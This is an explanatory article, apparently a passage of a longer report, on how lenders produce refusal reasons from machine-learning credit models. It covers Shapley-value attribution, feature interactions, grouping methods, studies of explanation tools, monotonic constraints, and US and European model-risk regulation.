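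The draft required more disclosure about intermediate results. If a principal reason was a risk score, the company would have had to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. In the draft's example, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, calculated from rental history and a credit score. The tenant would learn all of that, but not whether either input alone would have led to the higher deposit. The company would likewise have had to disclose inferences and their sources, for instance when an employer's system guessed an applicant's socioeconomic status from past jobs and location.

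The department revised the draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed some of the changes on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but objected that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The department has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, PYMNTS reported in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

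Lenders don't need a separate Colorado notice if the one they already send under the two federal credit laws also meets the state's requirements. They can add a short statement to it that an automated system influenced the decision. The older federal list of reasons will therefore probably remain the main part of what a refused borrower in Colorado reads.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day and follow the European pattern more closely. People there can ask how a system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules cover lending only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making, and California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that lenders hold.

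### One refusal under different rules

Some laws outside lending do require disclosure of weights. Since 2017, French public bodies that use an algorithm to make a decision about someone have had to disclose, on request, the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to that person's situation. EU rules require online platforms to describe the main parameters behind their search rankings and explain their relative importance. The French rule suits a points system for allocating places or benefits, but a public body that used a model whose factors interact would first have to decide what "weighting" meant for that model.

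The rules for lenders rest on different ideas of what an explanation is.

| Rule | What the applicant is owed | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | Some factors matter more than others |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Key factors in order of their effect on the score | Separate effects that can be ranked |
| GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive | An intelligible account of the logic | Somebody can summarise how the system works |
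| The Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | How different data would have changed the result | Somebody can test the system on altered data |
| AI Act, Colorado's statute | The role the system played | The system's part in the decision can be described |

The earlier lending example illustrates the difference. The lender's model gives a risk of 5 percent for the reference applicant, 8 percent with a late payment, 6 percent with heavy card use and 20 percent with both. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. An applicant with both problems could receive an American notice with the reasons "late payments" and "credit card use". The notice would be accurate, but it would be equally accurate if the model were additive, because the interaction doesn't change the names of the two factors or, in this case, their order.

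A lender would find it harder to describe the logic without mentioning the interaction. The interaction accounts for 11 of the applicant's 15 extra points, so a lender that described two separate penalties would arguably have failed to explain the principles it actually applied. It could fix this by adding a sentence saying that a late payment counts for much more when card use is heavy.

A statement of what the decision would have been with different data is precise whether or not the factors interact, but it depends on the lender's limit. With a limit of 10 percent, the applicant would have passed without the late payment (at 6 percent) or with light card use (at 8 percent). With a limit of 7 percent, only the first change would have been enough by itself, and with a limit of 5.5 percent, both would have been needed. The statement gives the result of each change separately, so nothing has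 to be divided between the two factors.

The lender has to get these results from the model, however, not from a list of shares. The Shapley values are 8.5 points for the late payment and 6.5 for card use. Subtracting each from 20 percent gives 11.5 and 13.5, both above the limit of 10. A lender that prepared its European explanation this way would tell the applicant that neither change alone would have led to approval, when either one would have.

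## How do lenders turn an interacting model into a list of reasons?

American lenders may choose how to identify the principal reasons for a refusal. FinRegLab's framework describes what large banks do when the model is a boosted tree ensemble or a neural network. They calculate how much each feature contributed to the gap between the refused applicant and a reference group, add up the contributions of related features, sort the totals and list the top four or five. The method divides the effect of every interaction among the features involved before the sorting, so no interaction can appear on the list as a separate reason.

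### Choosing a method and a reference group

Some early adopters trained a linear regression to imitate the machine learning model's outputs, then explained the regression with the methods they already knew. FinRegLab says lenders should not use such proxy models for notices, because a proxy cannot accurately measure how much each variable matters in the original model.

In the lender's model, risk is 5 percent for applicants with neither a late payment nor heavy card use, 8 percent for those with only a late payment, 6 percent for those with only heavy card use, and 20 percent for those with both. Suppose 10 percent of applicants have a late payment, 10 percent use their cards heavily, and the two are independent. The best additive proxy then adds 4.1 points for a late payment and 2.1 for heavy card use. It gives an applicant with both a risk of 11.1 percent instead of the model's 20. The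 proxy's reasons would account for 6.2 of the 15 points that separate this applicant from one with neither problem. Shapley values account for all 15, because they divide the model's actual output for this applicant.

Lenders now choose an explanation method to suit the type of model. They often use interventional TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree ensembles, with XGBoost, and they tend to use Integrated Gradients with neural networks. Some have begun to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features. LIME has become less common, though some lenders still use it as a baseline for judging other tools.

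By default, SHAP software often compares each applicant with a random sample of the data used to build the model. Many lenders use approved applicants instead, since the notice has to explain a refusal. Others use a sample of all applicants. A third group picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the highest achievable score, so that the reasons stay the same when the lender moves its cutoff. This is simple on an additive scorecard, where each factor has a fixed maximum, but in a model with interactions, the points an applicant could gain on one factor depend on the applicant's other factors.

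### From eight contributions to four reasons

FinRegLab uses the example of an invented applicant with overdue card accounts, nearly exhausted credit lines and a bankruptcy, and compares the applicant with a reference group of approved borrowers. The last column of the table comes from a later test, in which the lender replaces the four delinquency counts with zeros and reruns the calculation.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Shapley value | After clearing the delinquencies |
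|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Credit utilization today | 101% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Average utilization, last six months | 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
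| Bankruptcies, last five years | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The lender adds up the values that share a reason before choosing which reasons to print. If it printed the four largest values instead, all four reasons would be versions of "too many delinquencies", and the applicant would learn nothing about the rest of the file. Recent delinquencies on credit cards total 0.7, high utilization totals 0.2, and unsecured balances and recent bankruptcies total 0.1 each, so these four reasons go on the notice.

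The result depends on how the lender groups features. If it listed bank cards and retail cards separately, each would have 0.35 and they would take two of the four places. Utilization would take the third, and either the balances or the bankruptcy would be left off the notice. FinRegLab considers several measures of the same thing, such as the average and maximum card balance, good candidates for grouping, but says that correlation alone does not justify combining two features.

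With very rare exceptions, each feature may belong to only one reason. This rule prevents double counting, but it also leaves no place in the list for a combination of features from different groups. For ratios and interactions, the framework advises lenders to consider telling the applicant which element mattered most, for instance whether high debt or low income caused a poor debt-to-income ratio. Some lenders avoid compound features altogether because single ones are easier to disclose.

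Before sending notices, lenders check that the wording matches the direction of each effect. They often use a partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. If risk is high at both very low and very high credit use, "credit usage too high" would be false for some applicants. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each applicant, and the lines differ in shape when features interact. In the lender's model, the average plot would show a late payment adding 4.1 points, while the individual lines would rise by 3 points for light card users and 14 for heavy ones. A lender that makes these plots can see an interaction during development even though its notices will not mention it.

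### The test that reveals an interaction

FinRegLab tests a reason by changing the features behind it, as the example does by clearing the delinquencies. The lender replaces the applicant's values for all of those features with the values of someone chosen at random from the best applicants. The reason passes if the predicted risk falls and the reason moves down the list. In the example, the risk falls and the delinquency reason disappears, so the reason passes.

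The framework does not discuss another change in the example. The importance of the applicant's current utilization rises from 0.10 to 0.13, although the utilization itself stays the same. The values for unsecured debt and bankruptcies rise too. This cannot happen in an additive model with a fixed reference group, because a feature's Shapley value is then the height of its own curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height in the reference group, and does not depend on any other feature. The invented model must therefore contain interactions, at least on the scale on which the lender explains it.

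In this case the delinquencies and the other problems partly duplicate each other, so high utilization counts for more in a file without delinquencies. The eight values add up to 1.10 before the change and 0.46 after it. If the features not shown contributed the same amount both times, clearing the delinquencies lowered the output by 0.64, which is less than the delinquencies' combined value of 0.70. The notice would be the same if the drop and the combined value were equal.

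Half of the test is nearly automatic, because once the applicant has the same clean record as a typical approved borrower, the method will give delinquencies a value near zero almost regardless of how the model uses them. The fall in predicted risk is better evidence because it comes from the model and does not depend on the Shapley rule. FinRegLab also suggests replacing the features behind reasons further down the list to check that this would help the applicant less.

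Whether a list passes that second check can depend on how the lender groups the inputs. The earlier example had a short history and two late payments that duplicate each other. If the lender tests the late payments one at a time, they look like the wrong leading reasons, but if it replaces them together, they clearly come first.

Checking each reason separately in this way would not reveal that the notice left out an interaction. In the model with risks of 5, 8, 6 and 20 percent, replacing the late payment lowers the risk by 14 points and replacing the heavy card use lowers it by 12, so both reasons pass. To detect the interaction, the lender would also have to replace both at once. The risk would then fall by 15 points rather than the 26 expected if the effects were separate, which would show that the two factors interact.

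### Where the interaction terms go

 Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, worked out how to divide an interaction among the reasons for a refusal. They belonged to the model risk group at the bank Wells Fargo. They take a refused applicant D and an accepted reference applicant A, and divide the difference between the model's outputs for the two, preferably in log-odds. In an additive model each feature's contribution is simply the difference on its own curve. With two interacting features, they measure the effect of the first feature twice, once with the second at the refused applicant's value and once with it at the reference value, and take the average:

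E₁ = ½ [f(x₁ᴰ, x₂ᴰ) − f(x₁ᴬ, x₂ᴰ)] + ½ [f(x₁ᴰ, x₂ᴬ) − f(x₁ᴬ, x₂ᴬ)]

Nair and colleagues call this average the natural choice, since the two measurements would be equal without an interaction. For a model of the form b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂, it works out as

E₁ = b₁(x₁ᴰ − x₁ᴬ) + b₁₂(x₁ᴰ − x₁ᴬ) × (x₂ᴰ + x₂ᴬ)/2

Because of its last factor, the formula calculates the first feature's effect as if the second feature were halfway between the two applicants' values. In the lender's model, b₁ is 3 percentage points, b₂ is 1 and b₁₂ is 11. The late payment gets 3 + 11 × ½ = 8.5 points, which is its effect on an imaginary applicant whose card use is half heavy. Similarly, heavy card use gets 1 + 11 × ½ = 6.5 points.

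They extend the average to three features and then to any number, and show that it is the Shapley value with a single reference case. They consider the exact calculation practical for up to about 20 features.

In a GAM with pairwise terms, each main effect goes to its own feature, but a pairwise term belongs to two features, so Nair and colleagues divide it with the same average. Earlier, two ways of writing the lender's model gave a late payment a main effect of either 3 or 14 points. Its contribution is 3 points plus half of 11 in the first version and 14 points minus half of 11 in the second. Both equal 8.5 points, so the notice does not depend on how the lender writes the model. However, an applicant who receives a list of single features cannot see the interaction, which has its own line in the GAM.

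### Adding up features, or grouping them first

The framework's procedure calculates a Shapley value for each feature and then adds up the values in each group. FinRegLab considers this valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. The group totals still add up to the whole gap. But a lender could instead treat each group as a single feature from the start, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) notes that this does not generally give the same totals.

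In the earlier model, the applicant's late payment, heavy card use and thin file together add 23 points of risk, and 6 of those points require all three problems. The lender could report the late payment and heavy card use under one reason.

| Method | Late payment | Heavy card use | Both together | Thin file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, then added up | 10.5 | 8.5 | 19 | 4 |
| Owen values | 10 | 8 | 18 | 5 |

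The ordinary calculation divides the 6 points among three features, so the group gets 4. If the group counts as one unit, it gets half, or 3. Owen values, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, still give each feature a number, but the values within a group add up to what the group would get as a single unit. They average only over orders in which the members of a group come one after another.

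The two approaches give the same totals if the model has no interactions among more than two features. Both split a pairwise interaction equally when the features belong to different groups, and both assign all of it to one group when the features belong to that group. A lender whose model has at most pairwise interactions can therefore safely add up the values, but one that uses deep trees or a neural network has to decide which totals it wants.

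Nair and colleagues give an example where the choice matters. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features, trained a neural network to predict default and explained two refusals. Their reference applicant had a default risk of 1.6 percent. The second refused applicant had four accounts at least 30 days past due and a risk of 85.8 percent. The table shows the contributions in log-odds and as shares of the 5.9 gap between these two applicants.

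| Group | Separate values added up | Group treated as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts and amounts (three features) | 4.546 (76.9%) | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Credit age (one feature) | 1.565 (26.5%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Balances (two features) | −0.173 (−2.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilization (two features) | −0.025 (−0.4%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

Credit age is not grouped with other features in either column, yet its contribution rises by 14 percent when the researchers group the others. Credit age would get half of any interaction with one other feature in either calculation, so the rise must come from the network combining credit age with at least two features from the same group. The researchers plotted the two pairs of features that showed interactions, one of utilization measures and one of debt measures, and neither includes credit age. The reasons are in the same order in both columns,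 so this applicant's notice would not change, but grouping could reverse two reasons whose contributions are close.

### Do the tools pick the right features?

Blattner and colleagues also tested explanation tools in the 2023 study cited in the accuracy comparison. They sampled 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10 percent under their XGBoost model, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies and four open-source tools then identified the four features most responsible for each refusal. All nine used some form of SHAP or LIME.

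The researchers measured fidelity, meaning how reliably a tool finds features related to the refusal, with two tests. First, they checked whether the model would accept other applicants with nearly the same values on the four features. If the four features explain the refusal, the model should accept few of these applicants. Second, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded how many refused applicants crossed the 10 percent line. They also ran both tests on random sets of four features for comparison.

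| How the four features were chosen | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: accepted after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: accepted after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk (four tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, XGBoost and a large neural network, the four SHAP tools did far better than LIME, which was only slightly better than chance. On the logistic regression, LIME did best on the second test, probably because it fits a linear formula and the model is linear in log-odds. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring sign, so a feature that helped the applicant could appear as a reason for refusal. On the complex models, only about a fifth of the neighbours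 these two tools led to were accepted.

Even the best tool's changes got only 15 percent of the refused applicants accepted by the complex models. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since changing four out of several hundred can rarely move a prediction far, and partly to applicants who were far above the cutoff. They also point out that neighbours who share four features tend to share many correlated ones. The first test therefore also measures the effect of the correlated features, while the second changes only the four.

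For the same reason, a list could pass the first test without naming anything the model relies on, if its features are only correlated with the ones that matter. To check for this, the researchers also changed the four features most closely correlated with the named ones. Changing the named features lowered the risk more than changing the correlated ones did in every comparison for the four SHAP tools, but in only 56 percent of comparisons for LIME.

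Neither test checks the individual contributions. The second test changes all four features together, so its result includes any interactions among them, and a tool could pass even if it divided those interactions misleadingly. The tests support the claim that SHAP finds influential features in complex credit models, but not the claim that a feature with twice the Shapley value matters twice as much.

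### How often the tools agree

The researchers measured consistency by counting how many of the four features two tools shared for the same applicant and model. They then grouped the features into broader categories and counted again.

| Average overlap, out of four | Single features | 56 categories, by loan product and type of information | 14 categories, by type of information | 4 categories, by loan product |
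|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, complex models | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| LIME, complex models | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| SHAP, logistic regression | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| LIME, logistic regression | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The SHAP rows cover the four tools that ranked features by how much they raised the risk. On complex models, two such tools typically disagreed about more than half of the reasons. Blattner and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among the good tools disappears once related features count as the same. The correlations partly support this, since features that two SHAP tools ranked in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, against 0.17 for random pairs. But the overlap supports it only when features are grouped into four categories, and a category such as "credit card" is too vague to be a reason. With 56 categories, which are closer to real reason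 codes, the overlap rises only from 1.8 to 2.1.

Some of the increase in agreement is also automatic, because two lists have fewer ways to differ when there are fewer categories. Grouping raised agreement more for the LIME tools than for the SHAP tools, although the LIME tools had done worse on most of the fidelity tests. Agreement between two grouped lists is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

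The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. With the four SHAP tools, XGBoost and the large neural network shared an average of 30 percent of their four features. Some difference is expected, since two models can learn different patterns from the same data and an accurate tool should report them.

The study used real credit records, so nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal. The researchers could say that one tool did better than another, or better than chance, but not that a tool had found the most important features. The credit bureau that supplied the data required them to hide some feature names, which kept the companies from translating features into reason codes. The study therefore did not test the step in which the framework turns eight contributions into four phrases. All 3,000 refusals came from the XGBoost model, and some of those applicants may have been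 below the 10 percent line in the other models.

### Checking reasons against a known formula

Real credit files don't show the true reasons for a refusal, so Burakov and Agus Sudjianto, who was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers, simulated files in which a known formula sets each applicant's risk. They could then compare the reasons from a trained XGBoost model with the reasons from the formula. They put the features into six groups, such as delinquencies and revolving credit (mainly credit cards), and treated each group as one unit. The model refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. For each of 400 refused applicants in each of five simulations, the researchers took the gap in log-odds between that applicant and 50 others who had narrowly passed, and divided it among the six groups.

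The model and the formula gave the same leading reason for 93 percent of applicants. When the researchers replaced XGBoost with either of two other tree methods, the leading reason stayed the same for at least 94 percent. These figures are much more reassuring than the overlaps in the earlier study, but the task was easier because there were six groups instead of hundreds of features and only the first reason had to match. Both sides of the comparison also used the Shapley rule, so the 93 percent shows that errors in the trained model seldom changed the leading reason, not whether the rule gives the right one.

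The choice of reference applicants made a larger difference. The researchers compared each refused applicant first with 50 drawn at random from those who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of applicants. The table shows the most pronounced change from delinquencies to revolving credit. That applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available credit.

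| Contribution to the gap, in log-odds | Random narrow passes | Similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquencies | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other three groups | −0.44 | 0.01 |

The random reference applicants also used 53 percent of their credit on average, but only about half had any delinquency, so delinquencies account for the gap. The similar reference applicants all had a delinquency but used only 27 percent of their credit, so revolving credit accounts for most of it. Both columns are correct divisions of nearly the same total. After choosing a reference group, the lender would still have to decide what to print, because a contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

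The contribution from the age of the credit file is stranger. This applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, while the random reference applicants' oldest accounts averaged under seven years, yet file age counts against the applicant and ranks second. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built an interaction into the formula, so that a young file lowers the risk when utilization is high. For each reference applicant, the contribution of file age under the formula is

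(τ of the applicant − τ of the reference) × (0.6 − 3.4 × average utilization of the two)

where τ is close to 1 for files much younger than four years and close to 0 for much older ones. This is the halfway rule from the Wells Fargo paper again. When the two applicants' average utilization is above about 18 percent, the second bracket is negative, and having the older file becomes a disadvantage.

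The researchers warn that this does not mean long credit histories are bad in real lending. But a lender with such a model could send the applicant a notice listing delinquencies and length of credit history as reasons, and the applicant would assume that 24 years was too short. To prevent this, the lender would have to explain that the model counts a long credit history against applicants whose card use is high.

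## Do explanation duties push lenders toward simpler models?

A lender could avoid explaining why a 24-year credit history counts against an applicant by building a model in which a longer history never raises the predicted risk. Financial firms have worried that having to explain their models would force them to accept many such restrictions. When US regulators asked for information about the industry's use of AI in 2021, dealers feared new rules that would stifle hard-to-explain models, according to WatersTechnology's *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*. The dealers had an obvious interest in avoiding such rules.

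The worry is that lenders use simpler models because they have to explain their decisions, and that these models are less accurate. There is good evidence that some lenders simplify their models, and researchers can measure how much a particular restriction reduces accuracy. They know much less about why lenders simplify.

### How lenders restrict their models

Some lenders, software vendors and sellers of credit scores severely limit the complexity of their models as a matter of policy, according to FinRegLab's 2026 framework. Others try several limits during development and weigh the gain in explainability against the loss of accuracy. They may limit the depth of trees, the number of layers in a network or the number of inputs each unit can combine, or require effects to be linear and run in one direction, with a few exceptions.

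Limiting tree depth directly reduces interactions. If each tree in an ensemble makes only one split, it uses a single feature, so the sum of the trees is a GAM. If no path through any tree has more than two splits, the ensemble has no interactions among more than two features, at least on the scale where the trees are added.

Even before machine learning, lenders' models were not always additive. Some lenders build separate scorecards for different groups of applicants, usually fewer than a dozen, so a factor's effect can depend on the group. Lenders that use logistic regression also add credit policy rules, or overlays, for relationships the model cannot capture. For example, a lender might score applicants with an additive model but automatically refuse anyone who has both a recent late payment and credit cards near their limits. The decision then includes an interaction that the score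 lacks. FinRegLab says machine learning may reduce the need for such rules, so a lender that keeps a simple model may have a more complicated decision process.

FinRegLab does not count how many lenders impose each limit. Its framework reflects the experience of large banks that build their own machine learning models, so it provides little evidence about lenders that never adopted the technology. Machine learning was already common by 2023. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reported that machine learning models decided applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small business owners every week. JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth helped fund that research, although FinRegLab describes its analysis as independent.

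### Making an effect run in one direction

A monotonic constraint forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature increases. For a feature that may only raise the risk, the requirement is

f(a, z) ≤ f(b, z) whenever a < b

where a and b are two values of the feature, and z stands for any fixed values of all the others.

XGBoost can enforce a rule that the prediction never falls as a feature rises, and it does so while building each tree. It rejects a split on the feature if applicants with higher values would get a lower prediction than those with lower values. To stop later splits from reversing the order, it uses the midpoint between the two predictions as a ceiling for the lower side and a floor for the higher side. Because every tree follows the rule, their sum does too.

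The monotonicity constraint lets a lender truthfully say that an applicant's value was too high or too low. Suppose more late payments can never lower the predicted risk, and the lender explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with approved borrowers. If late payments have a positive Shapley value, the applicant must have more of them than at least some of those borrowers, because having the same number or fewer could not add to the risk. The lender can then fairly give "too many late payments" as a reason. This guarantee holds for the interventional value function but not the conditional one.

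A model can satisfy a monotonic constraint and still contain interactions. The lender's model with risks of 5, 8, 6 and 20 percent satisfies one for each problem, because having either problem always raises the risk. The interaction still accounts for 11 of the 15 extra points, and the lender needs a convention to divide those 11 points between the two problems. The constraint rules out only interactions that reverse an effect, such as a long credit history becoming a disadvantage when card use is high.

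Accuracy suffers most clearly when risk is high at both ends of a feature's range. FinRegLab gives the example of total credit. Too little may mean a borrower has a short credit history, but too much can also be risky, especially if the borrower has used most of it. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants with little, moderate and high total credit.

| Total credit | True risk | Best estimate if more credit can never lower the risk |
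|---|---|---|
| Little | 8% | 6% |
| Moderate | 4% | 6% |
| High | 12% | 12% |

The constrained model predicts the same default risk for applicants with little credit as for those with a moderate amount, and its AUC is 0.59 instead of 0.62. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 7 percent, it will now approve the applicants with little credit, who default twice as often as those with a moderate amount.

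FinRegLab warns that a constraint could reduce accuracy in a case like this and suggests that developers use another variable to capture the opposite trend. Here, one feature could record whether an applicant has little credit and another whether the applicant has a lot. The model would start at 4 percent and add 4 points for little credit or 8 points for a lot. Each feature could only raise the risk, and the model would still reproduce all three risks exactly. With this extra work, the lender could give a direction in its explanation, writing "too little credit" or "too much credit" as appropriate.

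American law does not require lenders to state a direction, so those that constrain a model for this reason are doing more than they legally have to. FinRegLab says some lenders want their notices to be useful to customers and to prompt fewer complaints. Lenders also constrain models for reasons unrelated to notices. The people who validate a bank's models look for relationships that make economic sense, and an odd bump in a curve may be noise in the training data. If it is, removing it makes the model more accurate for new applicants.

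Evidence from real credit data gives only a rough idea of how much predictive performance lenders lose by constraining a model. One of the six models that technology companies supplied for the 2023 study by Blattner and colleagues was an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints. The researchers did not identify which AUC belonged to this model, but it was either within 0.008 of their own XGBoost model's AUC or 0.027 below it. Even the exact figure would not isolate the effect of the constraints, because the companies made many other choices of their own.

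Lenders that avoid ratios to keep their notices simple may not end up with simpler models. If a lender replaces the debt-to-income ratio with separate features for debt and income, a boosted tree model can still learn that the same debt is riskier at a lower income by approximating the ratio with many small splits. The ratio's effect then becomes an interaction between debt and income, which Shapley values divide by convention. An additive model is more likely to lose accuracy from this change, because separate curves for debt and income cannot represent a risk that jumps when the ratio passes a threshold.

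### Other reasons to keep models simple

Many lenders would limit their models even if they never had to send a notice. FinRegLab reports that banks worry about overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data and then predicts badly for new applicants. This risk grows as the number of features approaches the number of past borrowers. Each feature also costs money, because the bank must check its data quality during development and in daily use. Some lenders therefore stop adding features once the gain in accuracy is negligible.

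Staffing and computer systems also limit which models lenders can use. At some banks, technicians have to rewrite a finished model by hand before it can run on older systems, which is slow and can introduce errors. Small banks often lack the experts to build a machine learning model, and if they buy one, they still need people who can check the vendor's work. Some vendors reveal little about their models for competitive reasons.

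Banks and other lenders both have to give reasons when they refuse credit. FinRegLab says lenders that aren't banks may be more likely to use models with thousands of features, while banks tend to prefer fewer. A duty that applies to both groups cannot by itself explain this difference, although it could still push both toward simpler models. Bank supervisors examine banks' models more closely, which might explain it, but the comparison does not prove this because the groups also differ in the age of their systems, their staff and their customers.

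The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2024 and found that 75 percent already used AI. The firms considered data protection and privacy the largest regulatory constraint. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models, followed by a shortage of skilled people. The survey covered every use of AI, including customer service and fraud detection, so the answers may not describe credit models.

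A 2021 European Banking Authority paper discussed credit risk, drawing on a 2019 survey by the Institute of International Finance, a trade association. Banks used machine learning most for credit decisions and pricing. They avoided it for calculating how much capital they must hold, where they saw regulation as an obstacle because the models are harder to interpret and explain. The institute had an interest in showing that regulation holds banks back. Still, the pattern is informative, because banks used machine learning for decisions they might have to explain to applicants but avoided it for calculations that supervisors have to approve.

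Neither FinRegLab's accounts nor these surveys estimate how lenders' models would differ without explanation duties, so they don't establish that the duties cause lenders to simplify. This effect would be hard to estimate for American consumer lending, where the duty to give reasons is older than machine learning and applies to banks and other lenders alike. Researchers could compare models before and after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars in 2025, but the withdrawal affected all lenders at once and left the regulation in place. They could also look for models that lenders rejected because of notices, though the records are likely to be poor, since FinRegLab finds that lenders usually document the variables they include much better than the ones they leave out.

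### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks have to justify their models to supervisors as well as to applicants. Model risk management is the work of finding and limiting the harm a wrong or misused model could do. US regulators set out their expectations for it in 2011, and FinRegLab describes the practices large banks developed in response. Staff who did not build the model check its design and results, and some banks require a traditional model for comparison. Developers generally propose a more complex model only if it predicts better, but banks differ in how large an improvement they demand.

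These practices favour simple models when the difference in accuracy is small. On the public credit data, a GAM with pairwise terms came within 0.01 AUC of the best competitor, so a reviewer could reasonably reject the more complex model even if its explanations were perfect.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The revised guidance still says that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, but it does not require banks to use interpretable models. Validators can examine the theory behind a model, and where that is impractical, they can use other checks, such as measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.

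The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new approach more flexible and notes that it defines "model" more narrowly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit scoring models.

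Written guidance therefore puts less pressure on large banks to prefer simple models, although supervisors remain concerned about explainability. An OCC report lists lack of explainability among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). If the old guidance was a major reason large banks chose simpler credit models, we would expect them to gradually adopt more complex ones now. Even that change would be hard to interpret, because explanation tools and models are changing at the same time.

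The April guidance covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative AI and agents, which can act on their own. A later OCC framework for examiners (2026) mainly covers those excluded systems. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. The framework has little direct effect on the models discussed here, since FinRegLab says banks do not widely use generative AI to make credit decisions.

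European supervisors accept complex models under certain conditions. The European Central Bank's 2025 guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate capital requirements allows machine learning if the model is adequately explainable and its performance justifies its complexity. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, argued that regulators could accept less explainable models that perform better if banks add suitable safeguards. For capital calculations, it suggested that regulators might limit where banks use such models or set a minimum for the results.

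### Explanation tools that let lenders keep complex models

A lender that needs a list of reasons can keep its complex model, with no loss of accuracy, and compute the list for that model. FinRegLab reports that lenders have increasingly adopted Shapley values for this purpose. Banks experienced with explanation tools also spend less effort choosing one for each new model.

How strongly an explanation duty pushes lenders toward simpler models depends on what counts as an adequate explanation. If four reasons computed from Shapley values are enough, a lender can meet the requirement even with a model full of interactions, and has little reason to simplify it. If a lender had to describe how the factors combine, which American rules do not require, it would have a stronger reason to use a model with a few visible pairwise terms.

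Lenders cannot be sure that regulators will keep accepting these tools. According to FinRegLab, lenders, regulators and researchers were still debating in 2023 whether post-hoc methods let people learn as much about a complex model as they can about a traditional one. A cautious lender might restrict its model to avoid having to rebuild it later. That caution would come from uncertainty about the duty, so clearer rules could reduce it without removing the duty.

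### When should a regulator restrict the model itself?

A regulator could require lenders to use simple models, or let them use any model and check an explanation of it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare these policies mathematically. They assume that the lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or better predictions in a recession. They also assume that the regulator cannot understand the whole model and sees only a linear summary of its predictions in terms of a few features.

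The regulator prescribes what this summary must look like. The lender complies and chooses everything else about the model to suit itself. If the regulator and the lender want different predictions for the same applicants, the regulator should allow complex models when

min E[(f − g − xβ)²] < min E[(g − xβ)²]

f is the lender's preferred prediction, g is the regulator's, and xβ is a linear formula in the features that the regulator can examine. E is the average over applicants, and each minimum is over the coefficients β. The left side measures how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator the summary fails to capture. The right side measures how far a simple model would fall short of the regulator's preferred prediction. The regulator therefore does better with complex models when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's preferred prediction.

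The lender's model with risks of 5, 8, 6 and 20 percent illustrates the rule. In this example, all four combinations of problems are equally common, and the regulator wants the predicted risk to be 4 percentage points higher for everyone with heavy card use, because these borrowers would suffer most in a recession. The regulator can understand only the average level of risk and one feature at a time. The table gives the typical (root mean square) gap between the resulting predictions and the ones the regulator wants.

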